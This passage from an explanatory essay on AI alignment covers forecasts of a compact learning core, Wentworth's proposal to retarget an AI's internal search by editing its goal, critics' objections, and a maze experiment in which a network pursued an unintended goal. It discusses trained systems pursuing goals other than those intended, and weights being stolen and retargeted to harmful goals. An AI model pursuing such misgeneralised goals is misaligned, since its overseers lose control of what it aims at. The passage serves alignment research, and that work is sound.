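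Byrnes's forecast assumes not only a compact core, but also that language models will fall short, that early versions of the new method will look unimpressive, and that the finished version will need very little computing power. Yet language models can help produce knowledge that goes beyond their training text, as when AlphaEvolve used them in a search that found a new way to multiply matrices. The human brain shows that much more efficient learning is possible, so no one can rule out a sudden advance, but little direct evidence supports the short timetable.

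If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could build superintelligence, and monitoring large data centres would do little to prevent it. Researchers would have to work out how to make such systems safe while the method still seemed irrelevant. If progress is more gradual, they can learn from the failures of weaker systems, although they could still have little time to do so.

### Retargeting the search

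A compact core could leave researchers with less time, but it might also give them a simpler way to control an AI. Wentworth proposed one in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), assuming that researchers have very good tools for reading a network's internal signals. They would find the AI's own concept of what they want it to aim for, such as its user's intentions. They would then find the part of the network that searches for plans and connect the concept to that part as its goal.

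The search may call itself on smaller problems, so researchers would replace only the top-level goal. In the courier example, they would change the customer's address but still let the search set reaching the bridge as a subgoal. They might need to repeat this during training as the search and the concepts develop.

If this worked, it would solve inner alignment, the problem that a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. Developers would still have to solve outer alignment, the problem of choosing a safe goal. Wentworth himself doubted that the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, because aiming one at a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

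The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that a separate search might control very little. A network can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It may evaluate ten, or perhaps a million, so most of its success depends on the process that proposes them. Suppose one in 1,000 of the plans a network tends to propose would serve the new goal. A search that evaluates ten plans has about a 1% chance of including a good one, while a search that evaluates 10,000 is almost certain to include one. Giving a new goal to a search that evaluates few plans therefore does little unless the proposals change too.

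Another commenter noted that if someone changed the goal of the chess engine Stockfish from winning to having as many pawns as possible, its search procedure would still run, but its position evaluation and tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replied to such objections that a general search can produce new heuristics by relaxing the problem's constraints. He also pointed out that people can take on very different tasks, from finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice to shipping books abroad by Christmas. Shah accepted that a network could have this structure, but still expected real systems to depend more on heuristics suited to their training.

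If an AI's goals are spread across many heuristics, researchers can't change them all in one place. This could matter even in a network that looks ahead, such as Leela, whose bias toward safe moves sometimes overrides the right line of play. Changing only the goal of the look-ahead would not remove that bias.

The AI's concepts may also be too vague to use as goals. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that a network's concepts could correspond only roughly to what people care about. A powerful search would make this worse, because searching for high scores tends to turn up overrated options. If researchers could easily change an AI's goal, anyone who stole its weights might also be able to give it a harmful one.

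Retargeting has some experimental support in a very simple setting. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They found eleven groups of internal signals that tracked the cheese, and they could partly steer the network to other squares by editing these signals. But the network also tended to head for the top right corner, because the cheese had always been near it during training. Its goals were therefore partly retargetable and partly spread out, even though it had only one kind of task.

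The edits to plans in Sokoban and rhyming were just as narrow. Giving a language model a goal in words is much more flexible, but it doesn't guarantee the model will pursue only that goal. To replace the goal inside the model, researchers would first have to find a search process that the model uses across many subjects.
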